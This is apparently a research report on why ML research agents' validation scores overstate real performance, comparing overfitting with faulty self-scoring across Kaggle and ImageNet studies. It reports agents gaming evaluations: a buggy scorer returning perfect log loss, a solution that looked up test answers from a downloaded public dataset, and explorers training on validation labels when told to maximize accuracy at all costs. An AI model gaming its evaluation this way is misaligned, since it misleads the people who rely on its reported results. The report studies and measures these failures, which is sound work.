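Unequal errors are harder to notice. When each program contains its own scoring code, one may be scored on 1,000 items and another on 100. If both are equally good, the score from 100 items has an error more than three times as large, so it is more likely to be extreme. Among many such candidates, the program with the best score will usually be one that was measured badly. Some programs may also score well on the validation data for reasons that don't carry over to the real task, as one of Smith's motif programs did.

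The number of candidates is uncertain too, because the log doesn't include the agent's private comparisons. The LLM may also have read about methods that other people selected on the same public data, so some of the selection may have happened before the run began.

When every step reuses the same validation set, the biases of successive steps partly cancel. If the current program's score is too high by luck, the next program has to beat that inflated score, and its measured gain is too small unless the same luck inflates its score too. Multiplying the bias of one step by the number of steps would therefore exaggerate the total. Over a whole run, the reported gain is too high by the inflation in the final program's score minus the inflation in the starting program's score.

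The formulas also cover only sampling error, not scoring bugs or evaluation exploits.

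## Kaggle experiments: overfitting or unreliable scoring?

Both sampling error and faulty scoring code can make a validation score too high. In two studies of Kaggle competitions, largely the same team at Meta reached different conclusions about which was the cause. Toledo and colleagues saw validation results keep improving while test results stalled, and called this overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues later changed how candidates are scored, and test results no longer stalled. They concluded that unreliable scoring, rather than overfitting, had caused the problem.

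An agent that overfits needs more validation data or less feedback from that data, whereas an agent with unreliable scores needs better scoring code and can keep searching.

### A gap that grows during the run

Toledo and colleagues tracked two medal rates through each run. They calculated the perceived rate from the agent's validation scores and the actual rate from its test scores. Over 24 hours, AIDE's perceived rate kept climbing while its actual rate levelled off and fell slightly. The gap between the two rates was smaller for agents with the newer AIRA operators.

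That advantage did not last in a repeat of the experiment with 90-hour runs. AIDE again levelled off. AIRA's tree search improved until about hour 50 and then got worse, and its greedy search peaked at about 53% before declining too. Perceived rates kept rising, and the AIRA agents ended up with about the same gap as AIDE.

The decline in medal rate is more informative than the gap. These agents replace their leading candidate only when another has a better validation score, so a falling medal rate means that late replacements were often worse than the programs they replaced. The winner's curse alone would not cause this, so the later candidates must have differed in some way. They may have adapted to the validation data, or more of them may have had badly wrong scores, and either would produce the same two curves.

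### Giving the agent the test scores

To measure the cost of relying on validation scores, Toledo and colleagues ran an oracle experiment, which gives an agent information it could never have in practice. They compared three versions of each agent:

- The normal version uses validation scores to guide the search and to choose the final candidate.
- Another version searches with validation scores but chooses the final candidate by its test score.
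- The full oracle uses test scores for both.

| Agent (with DeepSeek R1) | Medal-rate gain from the full oracle | Share of that gain from changing only the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| AIRA, tree search | 9.4 points | All |
| AIRA, evolutionary search | 12.4 points | All |
| AIRA, greedy search | 15 points | Over 60% |
| AIDE, greedy search | 16.6 points | Over 60% |

Using test scores only to choose the final submission raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 percentage points. For tree and evolutionary search, using them throughout the run did not raise it further. These agents had already found programs that could win medals but submitted others.

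Greedy search lost up to about 6 more points while searching, which makes sense because a misleading score can keep it on a poor branch for hours. But the full oracle also builds on programs with lucky test scores, so some of these points may come from the oracle fitting the test set.

A less drastic remedy is to submit several candidates. Toledo and colleagues took the k candidates with the best validation scores and counted the best test result among them. With k = 3, the gain was about 10%, close to that from an oracle choice. Taking k candidates at random worked less well, so the validation scores were useful for making a shortlist, although they often ranked the wrong candidate first.

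Three submissions help only if someone can then tell which is best. For example, a hospital that receives three models needs newly labelled patient data to compare them. A selection set serves this purpose, but because it is a finite sample, the wrong model can also score best on it.

### Why the oracle gains are upper bounds

The oracle picks the candidate with the highest test score and then reports that same score, so it is subject to the winner's curse, just like an agent that picks by validation score. No rule for choosing among the same candidates could earn more medals on that test set, so the 9 to 11.6 points are an upper limit on what a better final choice could recover, and a real selection rule might recover much less.

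The medal threshold can make the difference large. Suppose an agent has ten equally good candidates, each with a true score one standard error below the bronze threshold. Any candidate chosen without the test scores has a 16% chance of a medal. If the errors are independent, the oracle gets a medal 82% of the time, because only one of the ten has to score above the threshold by chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, it gets one about 40% of the time.

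The oracle thus gains 24 to 66 points in a competition where no better candidate exists. If one competition in six were like this and the rest were unaffected, luck alone would raise the overall medal rate by 4 to 11 points. The real proportion is unknown, but chance could account for a substantial part of the measured gain.

The top-three result has a milder form of the same weakness. With three such candidates and independent errors, the chance of at least one medal would rise from 16% to 40%. The random-k comparison partly controls for this because it gets the same number of tries, but random candidates are often too weak to be near the threshold.

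*MLE-World (2026)* gives a real example of how small a score difference can decide a medal. In a competition on finding cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams have a perfect score of 1.0, so a gold medal requires a perfect score. A submission that scores 0.99996 has a percentile rank of 87.7 and wins no medal. An oracle that swaps this submission for one with a perfect test score gains a gold medal, even if the two would do equally well on new photographs.

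*OWE-Bench (2026)* also suggests caution, based on engineering tasks. It compares the final version from each of 576 runs with earlier versions from the same run. The best version in hindsight beat the final one by 0.028 on the benchmark's reward scale, but about half of that gap came from noise in the grading of one task. Choosing by the score available during development did not recover the gain, since it changed the hidden score by −0.0008, which is indistinguishable from zero.

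Another reason the Kaggle result doesn't prove overfitting is that switching from validation to test scores changes the scoring method as well as the data. In the agents that Toledo and colleagues tested, each candidate program calculates its own validation score, while the benchmark scores every submission on one test set with the same code. The oracle would therefore help even if no candidate had adapted to the validation data, as long as some programs calculated their scores inaccurately.

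### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 to remove this inconsistency. Their protocol, which they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Before the search begins, the researchers divide the labelled data once into training, validation and selection sets. Every candidate in every run uses the same division.
2. The agent receives labels only for the training set.
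3. When a worker submits a candidate, the coordinating program runs it in a separate container and calculates its score. The agent sees the validation score but not the labels behind it.
4. When the search ends, the coordinating program chooses the candidate with the best score on the selection set, which has played no part in the search.

One drawback of this protocol is that AIRA2's candidates train on only 80% of the labelled data, and the winner is not retrained on the rest before the test. The rival agents in the study could use all the labelled data. Someone also has to prepare a suitable split for each task, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that an agent could eventually do this.

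To test the protocol, the researchers ran AIRA2 without it. Agents in this version split the data themselves, often for five-fold cross-validation, and reported their own scores. Both versions had eight GPUs and up to 72 hours on the same 30 competitions.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
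| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Medal rate with the protocol | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Medal rate without it | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Gold-medal rate with the protocol | 20.0% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Gold-medal rate without it | 12.9% | 30.7% | 32.7% |

At 72 hours, the difference in percentile rank is about 3.6 standard errors if the two versions are treated as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

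Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a smaller effect of the protocol in their text (13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72) than in their table (15.0 and 19.7). The effect is large in both, but they do not explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is an uneven number of runs. The medal rates with the protocol are consistent with 90 runs, three for each of the 30 competitions, but every medal rate without it is consistent with 101. Averaging over all runs would then give some competitions extra weight, so the result could differ from an average over competitions.

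The evidence that performance declines without the protocol is weaker than the evidence that results differ with and without it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe performance without the protocol as peaking early and then getting worse. But between 24 and 72 hours, the mean percentile rank fell by only half a point, with a standard error of over 4 points for each mean, and the medal rate rose by one point. The table shows that the search stopped improving, but doesn't clearly show that it got worse.

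Most of the difference was also present after three hours, when the version without the protocol was 16.5 points behind. Overfitting through repeated feedback should start small and grow as the agent sees more scores, so it is a poor explanation for this early deficit. It could still have contributed to the deficit's growth from 15.0 points at 24 hours to 19.7 at 72.

After 24 hours, the two versions' gold-medal rates differed by only 1.5 points, although their percentile ranks differed by 15. This would happen if the best runs were about equally good in both versions, but more of the other runs in the lower-ranked version ended with a very poor choice. We would expect this pattern from occasional serious scoring errors, but the evidence is only suggestive because each medal rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

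### The case against overfitting

Comparing AIRA2 with and without the protocol cannot show why the protocol helped. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore also compared two ways of choosing the final candidate in the runs that used the protocol. One used the candidate's score on the validation set, which had guided the search, and the other used its score on the unseen selection set.

The validation and selection sets are the same size and come from the same data. If the search had overfitted the validation set, scores on it should have predicted test performance less well than scores on the selection set. But using one set rather than the other for the final choice changed test results only marginally. Test performance also kept rising over the 72 hours, even when the final choice relied on the reused validation set.

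In the published results, AIRA2's mean percentile rank rose between 24 and 72 hours in 24 of the 30 competitions and was already 100 in four others. It fell by about two points in each of the remaining two, but with three runs per competition, such small drops could easily be chance.

Oracle selection by test score would have added about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. Part of this remaining gap is luck, because oracle selection favors solutions that scored well by chance, so better selection could recover less than 4 points. The gap can't be compared directly with the 9 to 11.6 points in the earlier oracle experiment, which measured medal rates on different competitions with a different LLM.

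A bug in one agent's code illustrates what Hambardzumyan and colleagues think went wrong before. Entrants in the competition predict whether people preferred the first of two chatbot answers, preferred the second or called a tie. The measure is log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and grows when a program gives the true outcome a low probability.

The agent's program stored the true outcomes as names, such as "winner_model_b", but listed the possible outcomes for the scoring function as the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned a log loss of 0 for any predictions instead of reporting an error. In one demonstration, predictions that give each true outcome a probability of 30% should have a log loss of 1.20, but the faulty code returns 0.

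No other program can outscore this one, so a greedy search would keep building on it, and any agent that submits its best-scoring candidate would submit it. More validation data would not help, because the score doesn't depend on the data. Computing the score outside the agent's program removes the bug's effect.

Even a rare bug of this kind can also look like overfitting that worsens as a search runs, because the search always keeps the highest-scoring program. Suppose one candidate in 200 gets a perfect score by mistake. About 10% of searches would contain such a program after 20 candidates, 39% after 100, and 78% after 300. More and more searches would therefore submit an essentially arbitrary program, so perceived performance would rise while actual performance fell. The rate of one in 200 is invented, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not report how common the real bugs were.

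### Several changes at once

The protocol fixes the split, hides the labels, takes over the scoring and adds a selection set. Only the selection set was tested separately, and it made little difference. The large benefit must come from some combination of the other three changes, or from a side effect.

| Change | Problem it could solve | Tested separately in AIRA2? |
|---|---|---|
| Same split for every candidate | Some candidates draw an easier split | No |
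| Hidden validation labels | The agent tunes its program to those labels | No |
| Scoring outside the program | Bugs, misread scores and false reports | No |
| Separate selection set | The search overfits its validation set | Yes, with little effect |

Hiding the labels complicates the argument most, because it prevents one kind of overfitting. An agent that can see the validation labels may overfit in the ordinary sense by trying many ways of combining its models' predictions, keeping the one that scores best on those labels, and reporting that score. Under the protocol, the agent has to tune on its own training data, so the hidden validation set gives an independent check. The improvement could therefore come partly from preventing overfitting inside each candidate program.

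The comparison between validation and selection sets does not rule this out, because it shows only that the search did little harm by reusing scores from a hidden set. In the earlier agents, and in AIRA2 without the protocol, the programs had access to the labels, so they may still have overfit.

The disagreement is also partly about words. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean memorising the data, and they distinguish it from evaluation noise, which includes lucky splits. But selecting a candidate because it got a lucky split is an example of the winner's curse, and many researchers would call the result overfitting to the validation score. Their evidence counts against the narrower claim that the search stalled because it had adapted too closely to one fixed validation set.

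Lucky splits alone seem unlikely to explain a loss of 15 to 20 percentile points. In the tuning experiments that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed, giving each candidate a new split made overtuning only slightly more common overall. Those experiments used correct scoring code written by people, so bugs and self-scoring seem more likely causes of the loss.

The protocol may also have made the search faster. Five-fold cross-validation needs five training runs per score, while AIRA2's fixed split needs one. Agents without the protocol might therefore have tried fewer or smaller models in the same time, which could help explain why they were so far behind after three hours. An experiment that fixed the number of candidates as well as the time would help separate the effects of speed and accuracy.

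Finally, these results concern the choice of candidate and not the score that the agent reports, which could still be several points too high.

### A partial test with independent attempts

Brilliantov and colleagues came closer to separating the causes. Their main experiment used 29 competitions, 24 hours and the same LLM, GLM 5.2. They compared the candidate with the best validation score to the one with the best test score, and found that the difference, which they call the selection gap, depended strongly on the type of search.

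| Search | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session (Malena) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always continue from the latest candidate | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

All figures are percentile ranks or differences between them. Best-of-N had the largest gap, but its attempts could not learn from each other's scores, so adaptive reuse between attempts cannot explain it. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the scores were hard to compare because each attempt designed its own validation split. A single session, by contrast, can use the same split all day.

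A large gap between the results of oracle selection and a method's own selection can also reflect good candidates rather than bad scoring, because independent attempts produce a wider range of programs for the oracle to choose from. Best-of-N had nearly the same result as Malena with oracle selection but a much worse result with its own selection.

They then tried three remedies on best-of-N, this time with 12 hours per run:

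| Version | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent attempts | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Stricter instructions for validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed validation split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared starting program and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The fixed hidden split is the closest match to AIRA2's protocol, and it reduced the gap by only about one point. The candidates selected with it were no better than the ordinary ones, though they had less training data, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, if incomparable splits were the main problem, using the same split for every attempt should have helped more.

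Sharing a starting program reduced the gap the most, but mainly by removing the best candidates. The oracle result fell by 4.7 points, and the result the agent could obtain also fell, by 1.3 points. The confidence intervals for the obtainable results overlap widely across all four versions, and Brilliantov and colleagues say the experiment is too small for strong conclusions.

Neither explanation neatly fits another of their experiments. On 14 competitions, one Malena session had a gap of 2.8 points and three parallel sessions had a gap of 4.0. When the three sessions could send each other messages, the gap rose to 9.7. The final choice became much worse even though communication should have made it easier to agree on a validation method.

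These results do not directly contradict AIRA2's, because the agents, LLMs and time limits differ, and serious scoring bugs may have been rarer in the newer system. But the results suggest that a fixed hidden split does not improve every agent's results by 15 points. How much it helps probably depends on how unreliable the agent's own scoring was before.

### Limits of a reliable score

A consistent score can still be false. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and its best results beat the published record on 11 of them. When they read the code, they found that only six of these 11 results came from clean methods. On a task about financial questions, one solution scored a perfect 1.0 by downloading the original dataset from the internet, extracting the test answers and looking them up in a table. Hiding the local labels does not prevent this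 when the same labels are public elsewhere, and the lookup would also score well on a test set that uses those labels.

Even without exploits, AIRA2's success at 72 hours does not guarantee that the same protocol would work for much longer searches. On slow tasks, AIRA2's eight workers would produce roughly 24 to 480 candidates in three days, at one to twenty a day each. If 480 candidates were equally good, with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high on 10,000 validation items and 8.5 points too high on 200. Overfitting at this scale is therefore a much greater risk on small Kaggle datasets than on large ones, where it would be slight. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

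## Experiments that restrict what the agent learns from validation data

AIRA2 reused one hidden validation set for three days without clear signs of overfitting. Human researchers have reused public datasets for much longer. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has appeared in tens of thousands of papers, and each paper could build on methods that had already scored well on the same images. The scores have stayed informative, although in the worst case for adaptive reuse they would have become useless long ago. The reason they stayed informative may also determine how safely research agents can reuse their validation data.

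### How much people overfitted shared benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and ran published models on the results. (Researchers call the old images test sets, but because the scores guided later work, they served as validation sets.)

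| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

Recht and colleagues conclude that these drops occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because of overfitting. Overfitting should have hurt later models more, because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from, but later models lost less accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

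Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the difference in difficulty came partly from statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones, using a measure of quality based on human judgments. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in ImageNet accuracy unexplained. Some of those 3.6 points could still be adaptive overfitting, and the slope above 1 does not rule it out. Weaker models tend to lose more accuracy on harder images anyway, which could hide a small amount of overfitting in the stronger ones.

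Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching images, because their public and private leaderboards usually come from a random split of the same data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points, but in five it was larger. One of these five had a non-random split, and the others had very little independent test data, such as 90 public items or recordings from only seven people.

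A speech recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 items on its public leaderboard. If the labels had been yes or no, an attacker who combined that many random lists of labels by majority vote could have scored about 99% on those items. Among the top tenth of actual submissions, however, private accuracy was about a point higher than public accuracy. In another large competition, the public scores were about a point higher than the private scores.

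Roelofs and colleagues found more large gaps among top submissions than a simple model predicts from chance alone, so they don't rule out mild overfitting. They suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against it. Their result comes from many teams working separately, with a daily limit on submissions. No team saw all 24,263 scores, whereas a research agent remembers, or can look up, every score in its own search.

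### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that most models make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. By the formula for correlated errors, this much similarity reduces the inflation in the winner's score by a little over a third.

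That explains only part of the puzzle. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 images could reliably score about four times as many models as a standard bound allows. The standard bound already allows 257,397 models, but it assumes that researchers choose them all before seeing any scores. The difficult part of the puzzle is that researchers chose some models after seeing the scores of others.

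Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that researchers learn little about the validation data if they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best and ignore the exact scores of everything else. Mania and colleagues also mention that guessing labels is harder when there are many categories, and that researchers may forget older results. They expect several of these explanations to be true at once.

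### Few short descriptions exist

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies in machine learning have short descriptions. Even after a researcher has looked at thousands of scores, the winning method can often be described by naming a familiar type of network, an optimizer and a few settings. The number of short descriptions is limited, so probably none of them matches the quirks of a large validation set by luck.

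The argument leads to an exact bound:

1. Before anyone looks at the validation data, fix a list of M possible descriptions, and a procedure that turns each one into a model without using that data.
2. Take any one of these models. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its accuracy on n validation items is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
3. The chance that at least one of the M models is wrong by more than ε is at most M times as large, or 2M·exp(−2nε²).
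4. Set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε, which gives

ε = √(log(2M/δ) / (2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score of every model on the list is within ε of its true accuracy. The agent may therefore use the validation scores in any way it likes to pick a model, provided the model is on the list.

Each extra bit in a description doubles M, but M is inside a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, the bound is:

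| Length of description | Possible descriptions | Bound with 5,000 items | Bound with 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 8.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹ | 26.4 points | 8.3 points |

(The majority vote over 900 random lists needs 900 bits, one for whether to reverse each list. The bound for 10,000 labels is then 17.7 points, which leaves room for the actual error of 9.5.)

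The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. This expert understands "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an old technique. But a description can't simply say "use batch normalization", because that method came later. It may have become popular because it scored well on the test images, so a reader who already knows it may have indirectly learned something about them.

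Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two ImageNet models. The description of ResNet-152 took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the expert already knew AlexNet. The model's measured error was 4.5% (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses). A sharper version of the bound guaranteed a true error below 7.4% for the shortest description and 9.5% for the longest. The millions of numbers in the trained network don't count towards the length, because the expert can train a new network from the recipe.

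Unlike a human researcher, who cannot forget what later papers found, a research agent can start again with an empty memory. Bertran and colleagues used this to test whether a short description is enough.

### The ladder mechanism

They also limited what an agent could learn during its search, with a variant of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. The original version, from 2015, is a way to run a competition leaderboard:

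1. Choose a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and keep a record of the best score so far.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden labels.
3. If it beats the recorded best by more than one step, round its score to the nearest step, record it and announce it.
4. Otherwise, announce the old best score again.

Suppose the recorded best is 84%. Submissions that score 84.6% and 70% both get the reply "84%". A submission that scores 85.3% gets the reply "85%".

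With steps of 1 point, there can be only about 100 improvements, no matter how many submissions there are. A list of the submissions that improved the record, with their new scores, is enough to reconstruct the whole series of replies. The possible error therefore grows with the cube root of log(k)/n for k submissions and n items, much more slowly than the majority vote's √(k/n) when k is large. But the guarantee is weak for small datasets. With 50 submissions and 5,000 items, even the best step size leaves a possible error of about 18.5 points.

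Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets its own step size from the variation between two submissions' errors. Under an attack designed to exploit it, the score it reported stayed within the range expected from chance. On the real submissions to the photo-quality competition, it changed only a few of the top ten places.

The protection weakens if one person has several accounts, since each account gets its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee that requires an amount of data proportional to the number of accounts. Parallel research agents would have the same problem if each had a separate ladder and they shared what they learned.

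Bertran and colleagues' variant gives even less away:

1. Before the search, set a maximum number of submissions and a maximum number of improvements.
2. Score each submitted model on the hidden validation set.
3. Reply "improved" if the model beats the best so far, even by a single item, and "not improved" otherwise.
4. Stop when the search reaches either limit, and return the best model.

If four models score 80%, 82%, 81% and 84%, the agent sees only yes, yes, no, yes. It doesn't learn that the third model nearly matched the second, or that the fourth was a clear improvement.

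### Working out the one-bit bound

Suppose the agent is limited to 50 submissions and 7 improvements, with 5,000 validation items. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. When the agent reaches its j-th improvement, the j − 1 improvements after the first must be among the other 49 submissions, so there are at most C(49, j − 1) possible series of replies. For a given training set and random seed, each series leads to exactly one model, so the number of series can replace M in the bound.

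Bertran and colleagues divide δ = 0.05 equally among the seven checkpoints (the models that set a new best) so that all seven are covered at once with 95% probability.

| Improvement | Possible series of replies | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

At the last checkpoint, for example, ε = √(log(2 × 13,983,816 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000), or 4.7 points.

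Full scores would allow far more possibilities. An accuracy on 5,000 items can take 5,001 values, so 49 earlier scores could form 5,001⁴⁹ different series. The same argument then gives a bound of 20.5 points on overfitting for the 50th model. An agent with full scores might overfit by less, but counting descriptions cannot rule out overfitting by that much.

The ladder also doesn't remove the winner's curse. If all 50 models were equally good and didn't depend on the replies, the highest score would be inflated by the same amount whether the agent saw numbers or single bits. The bound limits the inflation at the end of the search. A model that scored high by luck can still keep a better one from being accepted, because the one-bit version doesn't require a minimum improvement.

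### Reproducing results from short prompts

Bertran and colleagues used eight datasets: three of images (one for training an image generator), two of tables, and three of text, covering sentiment, language modelling and human preferences. Claude Opus played three roles. The explorer searched for good models using ordinary validation scores, for up to several hundred rounds. The compressor read the explorer's logs and wrote a short prompt for each model that had set a new best score. A fresh reproducer then received only this prompt, the training data and basic starter code. It never saw a validation score and was instructed not to search over settings.

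The prompts were very short. In a separate language-modelling test, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, and reproducers given a 16-token prompt still matched its result. An 8-token prompt left out the batch size and two details of the network, and performance fell sharply.

Across all eight datasets, reproducers with 32-token prompts passed at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Reproducers with 64-token prompts also passed at 38 checkpoints.

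A reproducer passed if its validation result was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. This is lenient when most of the improvement comes early. Bertran and colleagues also ran reproducers with an empty prompt, which shows how far an agent gets on general knowledge alone:

| Dataset | Accuracy at end of search | Lowest accuracy that passes | Accuracy with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
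| Income from census data | 81.9% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| Synthetic gene data | 74.9% | 71.1% | 61.8% |

The first column comes from the one-bit searches, which ended level with or slightly above the ordinary ones. On the census and sentiment tasks, an agent that knew nothing about the winning strategy would probably have passed anyway, so the eight passes there are weak evidence that the prompts conveyed anything. The gene data are much better evidence, because the empty prompt fell well short of passing and the 32-token prompts passed at all four checkpoints. The plotted results also match more closely than the 5% rule requires.

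The formal guarantee for these prompts is weak too. If the LLM's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points with 5,000 validation items and 6 points with 50,000. Most strings of tokens are not sensible training recipes, so there are far fewer plausible prompts than possible strings, but nobody has a reliable way to count the plausible ones. Bertran and colleagues therefore treat the token limit as a rough measure of length.

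### Searching with one-bit feedback

In the other test, explorers searched three times on each of the eight datasets, using the one-bit ladder instead of full scores. On held-out data, they matched or slightly beat the explorers with full scores on every dataset. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between strategies that differ a lot, so they only need to know which is better.

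The agents may have had more than one bit of information to guide them, because they held all the training data and could have set part of it aside to calculate their own numerical scores. This would not weaken the bound, which allows any use of the training data, but it would make the lack of official scores matter much less. Jaffe and Sherburn's models used compute about half as efficiently when they saw no official score as when they could see one.

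On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, because an accuracy near 100% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. Validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, always within the margins. In some searches, the margins around an early and a late checkpoint did not overlap, so the improvement between them was not just luck. Margins of this size would usually be too wide to show whether a small late improvement was real.

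### Making the agents overfit

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, an advantage that comes from the validation data should disappear when a fresh agent works from a short prompt. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". They also made overfitting easier on several tasks. CIFAR-10, for example, had 200 validation images instead of 5,000, and 10% of the labels were wrong.

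The agents trained models on the validation examples. Some fine-tuned a finished model on them, some mixed them into the training data, and some trained only on them in a second phase. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result.

Reproducers then received prompts of up to 128 tokens.

| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction passed |
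|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Did not overfit by more than 10% | 6 | 58 |

The test caught every case of severe overfitting and also flagged six of the other cases (9%), which this table counts as false positives. Some of those six flags may have been correct, because the table counts a model that overfitted by 8% as honest, even though its result should still fail to reproduce.

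A failed reproduction would be weaker evidence of overfitting in ordinary use, where severe overfitting is presumably rarer. If one checkpoint in 20 were severely overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flagged checkpoints would be overfitted. For the rest, the prompt would have left out something important, as apparently happened on ImageNet.

### Why the tests may have been too easy

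Training on the validation labels is an evaluation exploit, as this report uses the term. It produces a huge gap, and the reproducer cannot repeat it without the labels. Ordinary inflation is much smaller. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and luck raises its validation score to 82%, a reproducer that scores 80% passes easily. The experiment therefore shows that the method catches blatant misuse of validation data, but not that it can detect inflation from the winner's curse or from many rounds of feedback.

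Some exploits would also survive compression. In the pizza request competition, the instruction to use the giver's username field takes only a few tokens. A fresh agent could follow it and get the same misleading result, because the training data also contains that field.

The normal searches were unlikely to overfit because their validation sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 items. If 300 equally good models had a true accuracy of 94% and independent errors, the best would score only about 1 point too high on 5,000 items, compared with 4.8 points on 200 items. With large validation sets, the winner's curse would therefore produce small gaps like those Bertran and colleagues observed, whether or not strategies have short descriptions.

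A better test would use a small validation set, hide the labels from the agents, and give them ordinary scores. Bertran and colleagues used small sets only when the agents could also read the labels. Schneider and colleagues found that overtuning was more common with smaller datasets, so a short description would have the most to explain in this setting.

Even when a reproduction succeeds, the bound for short prompts applies only to the model that the reproducer trains, not to the explorer's model. If the explorer's model scores 90% and the reproducer's scores 88%, the guarantee covers only the 88% score, and the difference could be due to luck, overfitting or a useful detail missing from the prompt. A cautious user could submit the reproducer's model instead. The ladder bound applies directly to the explorer's model, provided the limits were fixed before the search.

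Contamination is harder to deal with. Arora and Zhang's expert must know nothing discovered after the test set was created, but Claude Opus was presumably trained on many papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When a 32-token prompt names a popular method, the LLM fills in details that people chose partly because they worked on these same images, so the true description is longer than 32 tokens. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers improved gradually and that very short prompts failed, both of which would be unlikely if the LLM had memorised the best solution. This is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't address methods that became popular because they did well on the same benchmark. The synthetic gene data avoid the problem because no earlier researcher had tuned a method on them.

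### Summaries and fresh examples

A single bit of feedback may be too little when experiments are expensive and an agent needs to know what went wrong. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise for an agent that rewrites the prompts and tools of a second, programming agent. After each round, the first agent learns the validation accuracy, which validation tasks its latest change fixed or broke, and how often its code caused errors. It never sees the tasks or the second agent's attempts at them.

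Such a summary still contains a lot of information about a small validation set. Wang and colleagues used 50 validation tasks, so a list of successes and failures can contain up to 50 bits. Even after one such list, the simple bound is 62 points, too loose to be a practical guarantee. They measured the final results on separate test tasks. In 15 of 18 runs, the version with the best validation score did at least as well on these as the last version, so the validation scores were still useful for choosing a version.

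Another option is to replace the validation data during the search when new examples are easy to generate. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) studied coding agents that write programs to play games, where each new random seed creates a new test case. But in 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent chose to end, its last round of tests used only seeds it had already tried.

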